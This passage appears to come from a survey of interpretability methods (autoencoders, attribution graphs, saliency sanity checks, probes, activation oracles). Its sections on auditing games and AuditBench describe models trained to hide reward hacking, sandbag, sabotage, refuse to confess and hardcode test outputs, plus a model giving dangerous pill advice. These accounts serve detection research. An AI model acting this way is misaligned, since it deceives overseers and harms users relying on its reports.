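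Suppose x is (3, 4), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two together reproduce x exactly with strengths 3 and 4, and the third does so alone with strength 5. With λ = 0.2, the loss is 1.4 for the pair and 1.0 for the single feature, so training favours the single feature. The loss is lowest when that feature's strength is 4.9, because the penalty pulls strengths slightly below their correct values. Top-K autoencoders avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the K strongest features for each input.

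The output for each token is a short list of feature numbers and strengths. Training does not name the features, and nothing in the loss requires them to match human concepts.

### How features get their labels

To label a feature, someone usually collects the passages of text that activate it most and looks for what they have in common. The tokens that the feature makes more or less likely are another clue. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, labelled features by hand this way, sometimes starting from automatic labels, but generally found the human labels more reliable.

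There are far too many features for people to label them all. In November 2026, Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the insides of models, announced on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, that it had 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million explanations from its community. Language models write many such labels. One feature on Neuronpedia, from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, has two of these labels. One is "ict", and the other describes words with the root "ict", especially seizure-related terms such as "ictal", "epileptic" and "EEG". If the letters matter, the feature should also be active on "verdict", and if the topic matters, it should be active on "EEG". Anyone can test this by running the model on both words.

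Newer systems run such tests themselves. *SAGE*, an agent from 2025, tests and revises its explanations of what activates a feature. FeatureExplainer, described in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), generates several hypotheses about a feature, then refines and ranks them. DAFI, the agent in *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), also examines the feature's effects. It puts tokens into short templates to find out what activates the feature, then changes the feature's strength and records which tokens become more likely. It then writes separate descriptions of the feature's inputs, its outputs, and how they are connected. In the paper's example, a feature is active on words about cats, and strengthening it makes words like "cute" and "lovely" more likely.

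To score the input description, a language model writes texts that should activate the feature and similar texts that should not. If A is the share of the first group that activates the feature and B is the share of the second group that doesn't, the score is 2AB/(A + B). A description that is too broad gets a low B, and one that doesn't fit gets a low A. For example, A = 0.9 and B = 0.6 give a score of 0.72. The output description's score measures how much of the actual increase in token scores it accounts for, minus a penalty for tokens it wrongly includes. A language model rates the description of the connection from 1 to 5. DAFI revises the descriptions that score badly, for up to ten rounds.

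Liu and colleagues compared DAFI with *SAGE* (2025), the general coding agent Claude Code, and Token Change, an older method that labels a feature from its effects on the output. They tested Claude Code on 25 features and the others on 100.

| Method | Input score | Output score | Connection (1–5) | Tokens per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 78.3% | – | – | 0.80 million |
| Token Change | – | 27.8% | – | 0.005 million |
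| Claude Code, limited budget | 84.0% | 35.0% | 2.8 | 3.08 million |
| Claude Code, no limit | 94.0% | 54.8% | 4.0 | 13.30 million |
| DAFI | 91.4% | 66.7% | 4.0 | 0.76 million |

Among the features with reliable descriptions of both their inputs and outputs, the two had different meanings in 70.7% of cases. A label based only on the texts that activate a feature will therefore often describe poorly what the feature does.

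People did little of the labelling, but they still had to check the grading. Two researchers rated the connection for 40 features without seeing the automatic scores. Their verdicts on whether a description was good enough matched the program's in 95.0% and 92.5% of cases. When another language model repeated the grading on a larger set, its verdicts on the connection matched the original ones in 80.4% of cases.

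### Attribution graphs

Unlike a list of active features, an attribution graph shows how one feature leads to another, for a single prompt and a single output token.

Most language models are transformers, which have two main kinds of layers. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers process each position separately with ordinary units. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder reproduces the activations it receives, while a transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so its features can replace the layer's units. In the cross-layer version, a feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and all later ones.

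The loss again combines reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty. If y is the true output of an MLP layer and ŷ the predicted one, training minimises

Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ Σ tanh(c‖Wᵢ‖aᵢ),

where the first sum runs over the layers and the second over all the features. Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i, ‖Wᵢ‖ is the length of its contribution to the layers it writes to, and c is a constant. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a very strong feature costs hardly more than a moderately strong one.

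Replacing all the MLP layers gives a replacement model. The best one for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a set of varied prompts that the original answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence. To study a single prompt, the tool adds error terms that make up the difference between the two models. It also fixes the attention patterns and normalisation scaling factors at the original's values. The adjusted replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, although it may compute it differently.

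With those parts held fixed, each feature's direct influence on a later one is a simple product:

influence of s on t = aₛ × w,

where aₛ is the activation of feature s and w is the total weight of the connections from s to t. If a feature for Texas had an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.6 to a feature that promotes "Austin", its influence would be 1.2. The sum of all such influences on a feature is the input to that feature's activation rule.

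The full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so the tool removes the parts that contribute little to the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten while losing about 20% of the behaviour the graph accounts for. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections may remain. The reader labels the important features, groups related ones into "supernodes", and looks for paths from the prompt to the answer.

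How features are grouped depends on the prompt. When the test model had to complete an acronym for an organisation with "Digital" in its name, Ameisen and colleagues grouped three features that respond to the word "digital" in different forms and contexts, because only the initial D mattered for the answer. They tried to automate the grouping, but none of the methods covered all the cases they needed.

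The graph's error terms have no interpretation, and because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows what information moved between words but not why it moved.

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, using a transcoder with 30 million features. Their introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link from Dallas to Austin.

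| Step | Done by | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the prompt and the output to explain | Person | The Dallas prompt and "Austin" |
| Compute and prune the graph | Tool | Features and the influences between them |
| Label and group the features | Person | "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital", "say Austin" |
| Form a hypothesis | Person | Dallas leads to Texas, and Texas and "capital" lead to Austin |
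| Choose an intervention and predict its effect | Person | Without "Dallas", "Texas" should weaken |
| Run the altered model | Tool | New activations and a new answer |
| Judge whether the result fits | Person | "Texas" weakens, as predicted |

The graph contained the two-step path and a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both at once. The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers had to test their hypothesis on the original model. They fixed their feature labels and groups beforehand, then set the features in one group to a negative multiple of their normal activation.

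Inhibiting the "Dallas" group weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged. The model then named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" group weakened "say a capital" but had little effect on "Texas". Inhibiting "say a capital" led the model to give answers that were not capitals.

They also changed the middle step directly. They made a graph for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of features for California. When they inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The memorised link alone would not explain this, since the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

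Some of the agreement in these tests is automatic, because the method holds activations in early layers at chosen values, so effects on features there have to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat effects on the model's output as the most important evidence. Changing the output from "Austin" to "Sacramento" is strong evidence by that standard, although it doesn't show how much the direct link contributes.

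Other results are harder to interpret. In *Circuit Tracing*, Haiku added 36 and 59. Suppressing the features for the final digit 6 changed its answer from 95 to 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. Suppressing the features for the final digit 9 should then have given 92, as if it had added 6 to 6, but the answer was 91. Someone who had run only the first test might have accepted an explanation that the second contradicts.

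### Propositions that come from looking

The Dallas example began with a question that a user might have thought of without a graph. A poem that Lindsey and colleagues studied shows how an artefact can suggest a proposition nobody had in mind. The model had to write a line that rhymed with one ending in "grab it", and its line ended in "rabbit". In the graph, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the new line. The researchers had expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

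This suggested that the model had planned its rhyme. The researchers tested this by suppressing the planned words or inserting others at the line break, which changed the last word of the poem. Making one of these changes at other positions had no effect. They found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

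Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases come from these successes. Even in those cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The method is useful for finding mechanisms, but a user can't count on it to explain any particular prompt, and failing to find a mechanism is poor evidence that it is absent.

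### When a program reads the graph

Labelling and grouping the features in one attribution graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave this work to a small language model, GPT-5 mini, which describes each feature and sorts the descriptions into groups. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for a dense one.

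The team tested the program on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country. The program found a group for the middle step in 97. In two others, people found suitable features that the program had missed, and in the last one the pruned graph had none. The test is easy in one respect, because GPT-5 mini is given the prompt and can name Dallas's state without the graph. But suppressing the groups the program found made the correct answer less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely, so the groups reflect more than GPT-5 mini's general knowledge.

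Patel and colleagues also compared the program's groups with human ones on 15 graphs. In one test, another language model read a description of a group and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to it. It succeeded for 66.6% of the human groups and 80.8% of the program's groups of similar size. The higher score doesn't necessarily mean the program explains a graph better, because people sometimes group features that have different meanings but the same role in a calculation, and these groups are harder to describe. The program ignores the positions of features and the connections between them. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to show the known structure.

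Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, make more use of the connections. For every unit in the graph, their system measures how much each word of the prompt contributes to the unit's activation and how much the unit contributes to each possible next token. It calculates these contributions from gradients, much as a saliency map does, then groups units with similar patterns of contribution. One language model proposes labels for each group, and another predicts the measured contributions from the labels alone. The system keeps the label that gives the best prediction.

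The automatic labels for the Dallas question's circuit in Llama 3.1 8B scored about as well as an expert's at describing what activates a group (0.774 against 0.779) and better at describing its effect on the output (0.812 against 0.648). A language model did the scoring, and the system could choose the best of 20 attempts at each label. Interventions check the labels more directly. Switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of the model's original answer, "Austin", from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%.

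Arora and colleagues then examined a prompt that sometimes makes the same model give dangerous medical advice. The user complains about the model's "ridiculous" advice and mentions five leftover pills, and in 28% of responses the model recommended taking them all. Switching off a group labelled "pills safety redirect" raised the rate to 88%, though it also made 21% of the responses incoherent. Doubling the activations of a group that responds to the word "ridiculous" raised the rate to 90%. Nobody had to inspect the groups by hand to find these two, but people had chosen the prompt, the number of groups and the definition of harm.

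An agent can also decide which experiments to run. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.1 tools for examining parts of six circuits that researchers had already described. It made an average of 14 tool calls per part and often reached explanations similar to the researchers'. But it did no better than the same model given a fixed set of results to read once. There was also evidence that it remembered at least one of the published analyses, and agreement with experts is weak evidence of an agent's ability if it has already read their answer.

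The experts may also be wrong. Researchers had described one part of a small model as attending to the previous word, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently find this. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous word received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

*Circuit Oracle*, by Tan, Kabir and colleagues, describes a system that takes a question from the user, as a verifier does. The question is in ordinary language, for example whether a prediction depends on irrelevant features, and agents answer it by following the connections in an attribution graph. On three safety-related tasks, the system did as well as or better than specialised methods that don't use the graph. Unlike a verifier's "proven", its answer comes without a proof, and the user has to judge the evidence the agents found.

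Patel and colleagues instead searched without a particular question. Their program annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, and a stronger language model rated how interesting each graph was. The researchers read only the ten graphs it selected, and found two of them interesting. In one, the model was completing a sentence about a highway that "begins to follow the North". Features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". Automation let the researchers choose from many more graphs, but they saw only those that matched the criteria they had given the program.

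### Activations turned into text

Some of the newest tools produce artefacts that need less decoding. The Jacobian lens, for example, is meant to reveal steps that a model doesn't write down. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* page gives the example of asking how many legs a web-spinning animal has, where the unwritten step is "spider".

A natural language autoencoder goes further and turns activations into ordinary prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models together. One receives the activations h at a single token and writes a description z, and the other tries to recover the activations from the description. Training minimises the average of

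‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where AR(z) is the reconstruction. The finished systems account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. The loss doesn't reward true or readable descriptions, so the team first trained both models on summaries of text and added a penalty that keeps the writing close to normal language.

For each token, the reader gets several short paragraphs that may mention the topic, the likely continuation or a plan. Individual details are often false, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes and for claims that recur across neighbouring tokens.

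Researchers used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt, and the tool's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. They searched the training data and found such examples.

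In another case, the model correctly worked out that the answer to a sum was 491, but a deliberately faulty calculator returned 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had computed the answer before using the calculator. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the problem.

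Agents can read these descriptions too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an agent investigate a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the system that rated its answers, and to hide this. With the descriptions, the agent could find the cause of the model's behaviour without access to its training data. Features from a sparse autoencoder did not reliably help the agent. In this experiment, the agent read the descriptions in the team's place. The team wrote the agent's instructions and success criteria, and graded 22 of its reports by hand to adjust the automatic grader before using it on all the runs.

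## How far inspection can be trusted

An artefact can fail its user in three ways. It may be unfaithful, meaning it doesn't match what the network computes. People may draw the wrong conclusion from a faithful artefact. Or it may leave out a problem that nobody thought to look for. The saliency map of the four-unit network was faithful but could mislead a reader about x₂, and no map of a single point would reveal that the network measures distance from the centre of a square.

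### Saliency maps that ignore the network

Researchers usually can't compare an artefact with the truth, because nobody knows how the network works. But they can check whether the artefact changes when the network does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the last to the first. This destroys everything the network has learned, so a saliency map that explains what it has learned should change.

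Plain gradients passed this test, as did GradCAM, which takes gradients with respect to a late layer instead of the pixels. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through each ReLU, failed because its maps stayed the same however many layers the team randomised, in every network and data set they tried.

The team also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training set but learned nothing about how images relate to labels. For a handwritten 0, guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit.

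These maps look convincing because they trace the edges of objects. An edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness, produces very similar pictures without using a network. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird may assume that the network relied on the bird.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible even with several blocks of layers randomised, but the pattern of positive and negative values stopped resembling the original almost at once. The outline survives because the method multiplies each gradient by the input's difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel gets zero whatever the weights are, so a white digit on a black background always shows up as a digit.

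*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* repeated the weight-randomisation test in 2021. Of the eight methods it covered, all those that leave the gradients unmodified responded to the random weights. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) proposed a modified method that removes the leftover digit from the map. Passing is weaker evidence for a method designed to pass. A map can also change with the weights and still be wrong. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) found that the amount of change differs between models, so users need to test each combination of model and method.

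### Pictures of extreme cases

Feature visualisation has a different weakness, because it relies on synthetic images unlike any that a network processes in ordinary use. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks that process such images differently from photographs, so the pictures don't show how the units normally behave. In one network, the team could make the last layer's units produce any picture, such as the Mona Lisa. Altering the whole layer lowered accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another network, all 512 units in a layer produced nearly the same picture, and accuracy didn't change at all. A regulator therefore can't rely on these pictures to audit a network that someone else has trained.

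Most networks contain no such tricks, so the team also examined an ordinary classifier, Inception-V1. They made pictures for units in its last layer, where each unit stands for one known label, and compared the network's activations for these pictures with its activations for photographs. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between photographs with the same label, and 0 is the similarity between photographs with different labels. The pictures scored close to 0 in the first two thirds of the layers, which means that a "cat" picture was about as unlike a photograph of a cat there as a photograph of an aeroplane would be. Scores rose only in the last third.

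Even a perfect visualisation of the inputs that minimise and maximise a unit's activation doesn't determine most of the unit's behaviour. Suppose a unit has one input x between 0 and 1, and its activation rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. The activation might reach 0.99 by x = 0.01, or it might stay below 0.01 until x = 0.99. At x = 0.5 it would be close to 1 in the first case and close to 0 in the second, but the visualisations would be identical.

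Geirhos and colleagues proved that if a user knows only a unit's highest and lowest activations and the images that cause them, no method can guarantee a better prediction for other images than the midpoint between the two activations. This applies to neural networks in general, including trained ones. A better guarantee requires strong extra knowledge, for example that the unit's activation is a linear function of a single input.

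The theorem doesn't show that the pictures usually mislead. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using them to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis, and always with other evidence, such as real images. This fits Filan's account of artefacts as a source of propositions, which still need to be proved or at least tested by experiment.

### Features from random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*) asked whether a high score for a feature's automatic label shows that a sparse autoencoder has found something the model learned. They trained autoencoders on the activations of Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the activations of copies with random weights.

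A language model labelled 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each label to tell tokens that activate the feature from tokens that don't. In many settings, labels for the random copies scored almost as well as labels for the trained models, and the gap was smallest for the larger models. Scores fell to about chance in a control that gave each token a new random list of numbers every time it appeared.

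The control suggests that the high scores come from features that detect individual tokens. A random network normally receives the same numbers each time the same token appears, so the token leaves a recognisable pattern in the activations. One feature from an untrained model was active on "trainers" in texts about tennis clubs, medical simulators and running shoes. Its automatic label included the concept "nouns denoting people who train others", although the feature only detects the word.

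Heap and colleagues found a difference between the features that autoencoders learned from trained models and from random ones. In later layers, the trained models' features responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests that they were more abstract, while the random models' features stayed close to single words. The labelling scores did not reflect this difference.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the autoencoders more directly, using artificial activations that each combined about 20 features from a known set of 3,200. Some features were much more common than others, as in real models. Four autoencoder designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, Top-K, recovered 43%.

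Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the team compared normal autoencoders with versions in which some weights stayed at or near their random starting values.

| Measure | Trained normally | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Match with known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted changes to the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

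One of the partly random versions could turn each feature's direction by up to 37 degrees, which leaves room for learning and makes the comparison less damning. But the last row suggests that changing a feature can have the intended effect even if the model itself does not use it, which matters for anyone who uses interventions to check an interpretation. Korznikov and colleagues also cite disappointing results on practical tasks, including those from a 2025 study by Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind.

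Explanations of whole mechanisms can be wrong too. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe two groups that studied the same model on the same algorithmic task. The groups' explanations both seemed valid but contradicted each other, so at least one was wrong. Formal certificates of faithfulness are one response to this problem.

### What an attribution can answer

People usually inspect an artefact to answer a particular question. A loan applicant may ask whether a higher credit score would improve the chance of approval, and a doctor may ask whether a classifier relies on a watermark on an X-ray. Both want to know how the output would change if some inputs changed and the rest stayed the same. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of attribution methods, which give each input a share of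 the output, cannot reliably answer such questions.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. "Complete" has a different meaning here from the one it has for verifiers. It means that the attributions φ₁ to φₙ add up to the difference between the output for the input x and the average output over the baseline:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline.

A method is linear if, whenever the model f is a sum of functions of one input each, every input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients meets both conditions, as does SHAP, a popular method that averages each input's contribution over many combinations of the other inputs.

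The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range the question is about, as a black image usually does. It further assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave in either of the ways the user wants to distinguish and follow suitable piecewise linear functions elsewhere. ReLU networks meet this second condition unless they are very small.

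An example with one input shows the problem. Let the baseline be 0, and take the input x = 1 for these two models:

- A(x) = x/2
- B(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 3 ReLU(x − ½)

A and B both output 0 at the baseline and 0.5 at x = 1, so any complete method has to give x an attribution of 0.5 in both. But raising x slightly above 1 raises the output of A and lowers that of B. Nobody can tell from the attribution which way the output will move.

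Bilodeau and colleagues showed that one can always construct such pairs. Suppose a user applies some rule to the attribution to decide between two possible behaviours near x. Let p be the rule's guaranteed chance of being right about models with one behaviour, and q its guaranteed chance for models with the other. Then

p + q ≤ 1,

and tossing a coin already achieves ½ + ½ = 1. A positive attribution therefore doesn't imply that raising the input raises the output, and an attribution of zero doesn't imply that the input has no effect. One earlier study concluded from attributions near zero that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the results of clinical trials. That conclusion does not follow from the attributions alone.

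A method without a guarantee might still work well on the networks people train. To test this, the team trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five tabular and three image, and found the right answers by changing individual inputs. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near x, such as plain gradients, sometimes did much better on the tabular data but not on the images. The image results are weaker evidence about normal use, because the questions concerned single pixels and people generally read a saliency map by regions.

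The authors' remedy is to define the question first and then run the model on inputs that answer it. Suppose the question is whether the output changes by at least ε when one input changes by up to δ. If the model has a Lipschitz constant L, then n runs with random changes detect such an effect with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

and they never report an effect that isn't there. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each run has a 40% chance of detecting the effect, so five runs find it 92% of the time. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. A question this precise is also nearly a specification, so the user could put it to a verifier instead.

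*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) identifies another problem with ranking a model's inputs by importance when some of them nearly duplicate each other. Suppose income and credit limit almost always rise and fall together. Of two equally accurate models, one may rely mainly on income and the other on credit limit. Any single ranking used for both models must then be wrong about one of them or leave the order of the two inputs open. The proof assistant Lean has checked the four-line proof.

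### Auditing games

Finding a problem that nobody has named is a harder test. In an auditing game, one team trains a model with a hidden flaw, and other teams investigate it without knowing what the flaw is. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a language model trained to exploit weaknesses in the system that rated its answers, and to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

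The techniques in the game included having the model write the user's next message and having it continue plain text outside the chat format. Both can reveal information that a model has learned to withhold when answering as an assistant.

People can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer after the first time, but the AI agents described in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) can replay it as often as needed. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. It often fixed on an early hypothesis, so the team ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. In one run, interpretability tools suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often. When the agent asked for travel advice about Switzerland, the model told it to pack bottled water.

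Interpretability tools and a search of the training data by meaning were key to winning the game, but outside auditors may not have access to that data. The success rates may also somewhat overstate how well the agents perform, since Anthropic had used the same game to develop them.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes games in which auditors tried to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests. To win outright, the auditors had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that any other model was, and they had to give evidence that a referee could follow. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, access to the models' prompts and responses alone was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

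### Fifty-six models with something to hide

One game with one model gives little evidence about auditing in general. AuditBench therefore has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Half the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations and half from documents describing it. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods.

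The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It made 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools. It listed ten guesses at the end of each attempt and succeeded if any of them was right.

| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with varied prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
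| Forcing the first words of the reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Pushing the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's internals. Without the helper model, these tools did no better than ordinary chat. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. Steering the activations towards honesty made results worse, because the models often reported faults they didn't have and the agent followed up these false leads.

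Inspection helped in some cases. The agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, but in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance. With three other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15 attempts. None of the tools for inspecting the model's internals helped the agent discover the special treatment of Anthropic's researchers. The agent found this almost every time when the model wrote messages in the user's role, because the invented users often said they worked at Anthropic.

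An auditor can also fail to recognise the right evidence when a tool displays it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditing agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Stronger agents may make better use of such evidence.

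These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's earlier finding that interpretability was key. The way the models acquired their flaws may partly explain the difference. In AuditBench, tools for inspecting a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. On models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that implanted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop during ordinary training.

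Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the methods Anthropic uses before it releases a model. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the team had trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. This is a good result for a realistic procedure, but the sabotaging models had not been trained to hide what they did.

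### Why a malign failure might be visible

Christiano's 2018 post on worst-case guarantees also gives a reason to expect that inspection can find the most dangerous failures. He distinguished benign failures, in which a system is merely incompetent, from malign ones, in which it uses its intelligence to do something actively harmful. His argument applies to malign failures in models trained by gradient descent, the usual way to adjust a network's weights.

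Gradient descent makes a model intelligent only by improving its performance on the training data, so a part of the model that never does anything on that data cannot become intelligent. Since a malign failure requires intelligence, it has to use parts that also run during training, where conditions lead them to behave well. An inspector therefore doesn't have to search every possible input for the failure, because the parts that would cause it are already active on the training data.

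Christiano imagined aliens who breed humans in a simulation to solve mathematical problems. Judging by behaviour alone, the aliens might conclude that these humans always solve the problems they receive. If the aliens could look inside the humans' heads, they might find that the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise, and would stop as soon as they saw a way to escape.

One reader thought Christiano was assuming that AI systems do not generalise beyond their training data. Christiano replied that he was not. He said a model may act intelligently in new situations, but the parts that make it intelligent must have done something useful in training.

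The argument narrows the search but does not make the evidence easy to interpret. A network might use the same planning machinery for harmless and harmful ends, and an inspector who ran it on the training data would see only the harmless use. The inspector would also have to find the condition that changes the machinery's behaviour. The argument also does not cover a network that someone has altered by hand. Geirhos and colleagues inserted units that never activated on the training set but still controlled what feature visualisation showed.

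A commenter on the post objected that we probably can't guarantee that transparency tools will show every possible failure in a way people understand. On this view, inspection adds safety but can't provide the worst-case assurance Christiano wanted. Christiano called the argument subtle and easy to get wrong. He also thought that deeply understanding a model probably requires being much smarter than it, and hoped that amplification could give overseers that advantage.

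If developers train the model on examples of each failure that inspection finds until the failure disappears, many rounds of this might remove the failures that people can understand and leave the ones they can't. Christiano therefore advised developers who are at all unsure of their methods to treat a potential catastrophe found by inspection as a near miss, and to seriously rework the project before continuing.

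## Asking a second model about a network's activations

Probes and activation oracles are trained models that take another network's activations as input. Like a verifier, they answer a question, but they don't prove the answer. A probe is a small classifier that answers one question fixed in advance, while an activation oracle is a language model that answers whatever question the user types.

### Probes

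To build a probe, researchers collect inputs whose labels they know, such as true and false statements. They run the network on each input, record the activations h₁ to hₙ at one place in it, and train a classifier to predict the label from them. A linear probe computes

p = σ(w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ + b),

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and p is the estimated probability that the answer is yes. Training sets the probe's weights and constant and leaves the network alone.

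If a probe is accurate on new inputs, the activations contain information about the label, but the network may not use it. In the four-unit network from the earlier sections, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), so h₁ − h₂ = x₁ − x₂. A probe with the weights 1, −1, 0 and 0 therefore always correctly classifies whether x₁ is greater than x₂. But swapping the inputs doesn't change the network's output, h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + h₄, so the output can't depend on which input is greater. An experiment that swaps the values of h₁ and h₂ would show this, because the swap reverses the probe's answer without changing the output.

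An inaccurate probe is also weak evidence that information is missing. The output of this network depends only on the input that is further from ½, yet no linear probe can always identify that input. The activations at (1, ½) and (0, ½), where the answer is x₁, add up to the same four numbers as those at (½, 0) and (½, 1), where the answer is x₂. Any weighted sum of the activations therefore has the same total over both pairs, so it can't be above the threshold at both points in the first pair and below it at both points in the second. A more complex probe could identify the input, but it might also compute things that the network never computes.

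The choice of test data matters too. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained 20 copies of Qwen3-8B, an open language model, each to keep one of five words secret. Probes identified the word from the activations almost perfectly, even when the conversation was about something else. But the probes were trained and tested on activations from the same copies, so they may have learned to recognise the copies rather than the words.

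### How an activation oracle works

Each new question requires a new probe and new labelled examples. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this by training language models to answer many kinds of questions about activations.

An oracle is a copy of the model it examines, the target, usually with a small set of extra weights called a LoRA adapter. The target reads a text, and a program records its activations at some of the tokens in one layer. The user then writes a prompt for the oracle. It contains the layer's number, one placeholder for each recorded list of activations, and a question, such as whether a film review is positive. After the oracle's second layer, the program changes the oracle's activations h at each placeholder to

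h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖,

where v is the recorded list for that placeholder and ‖·‖ is length. If h is (3, 4) and v is (0, 10), then h has length 5 and v has the direction (0, 1), so h′ is (3, 9). The scaling lets the oracle take activations of very different sizes. It never receives the target's text.

Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on about one million examples:

| Task | Examples |
|---|---|
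| Predict the words just before or after the recorded activations | 600,000 |
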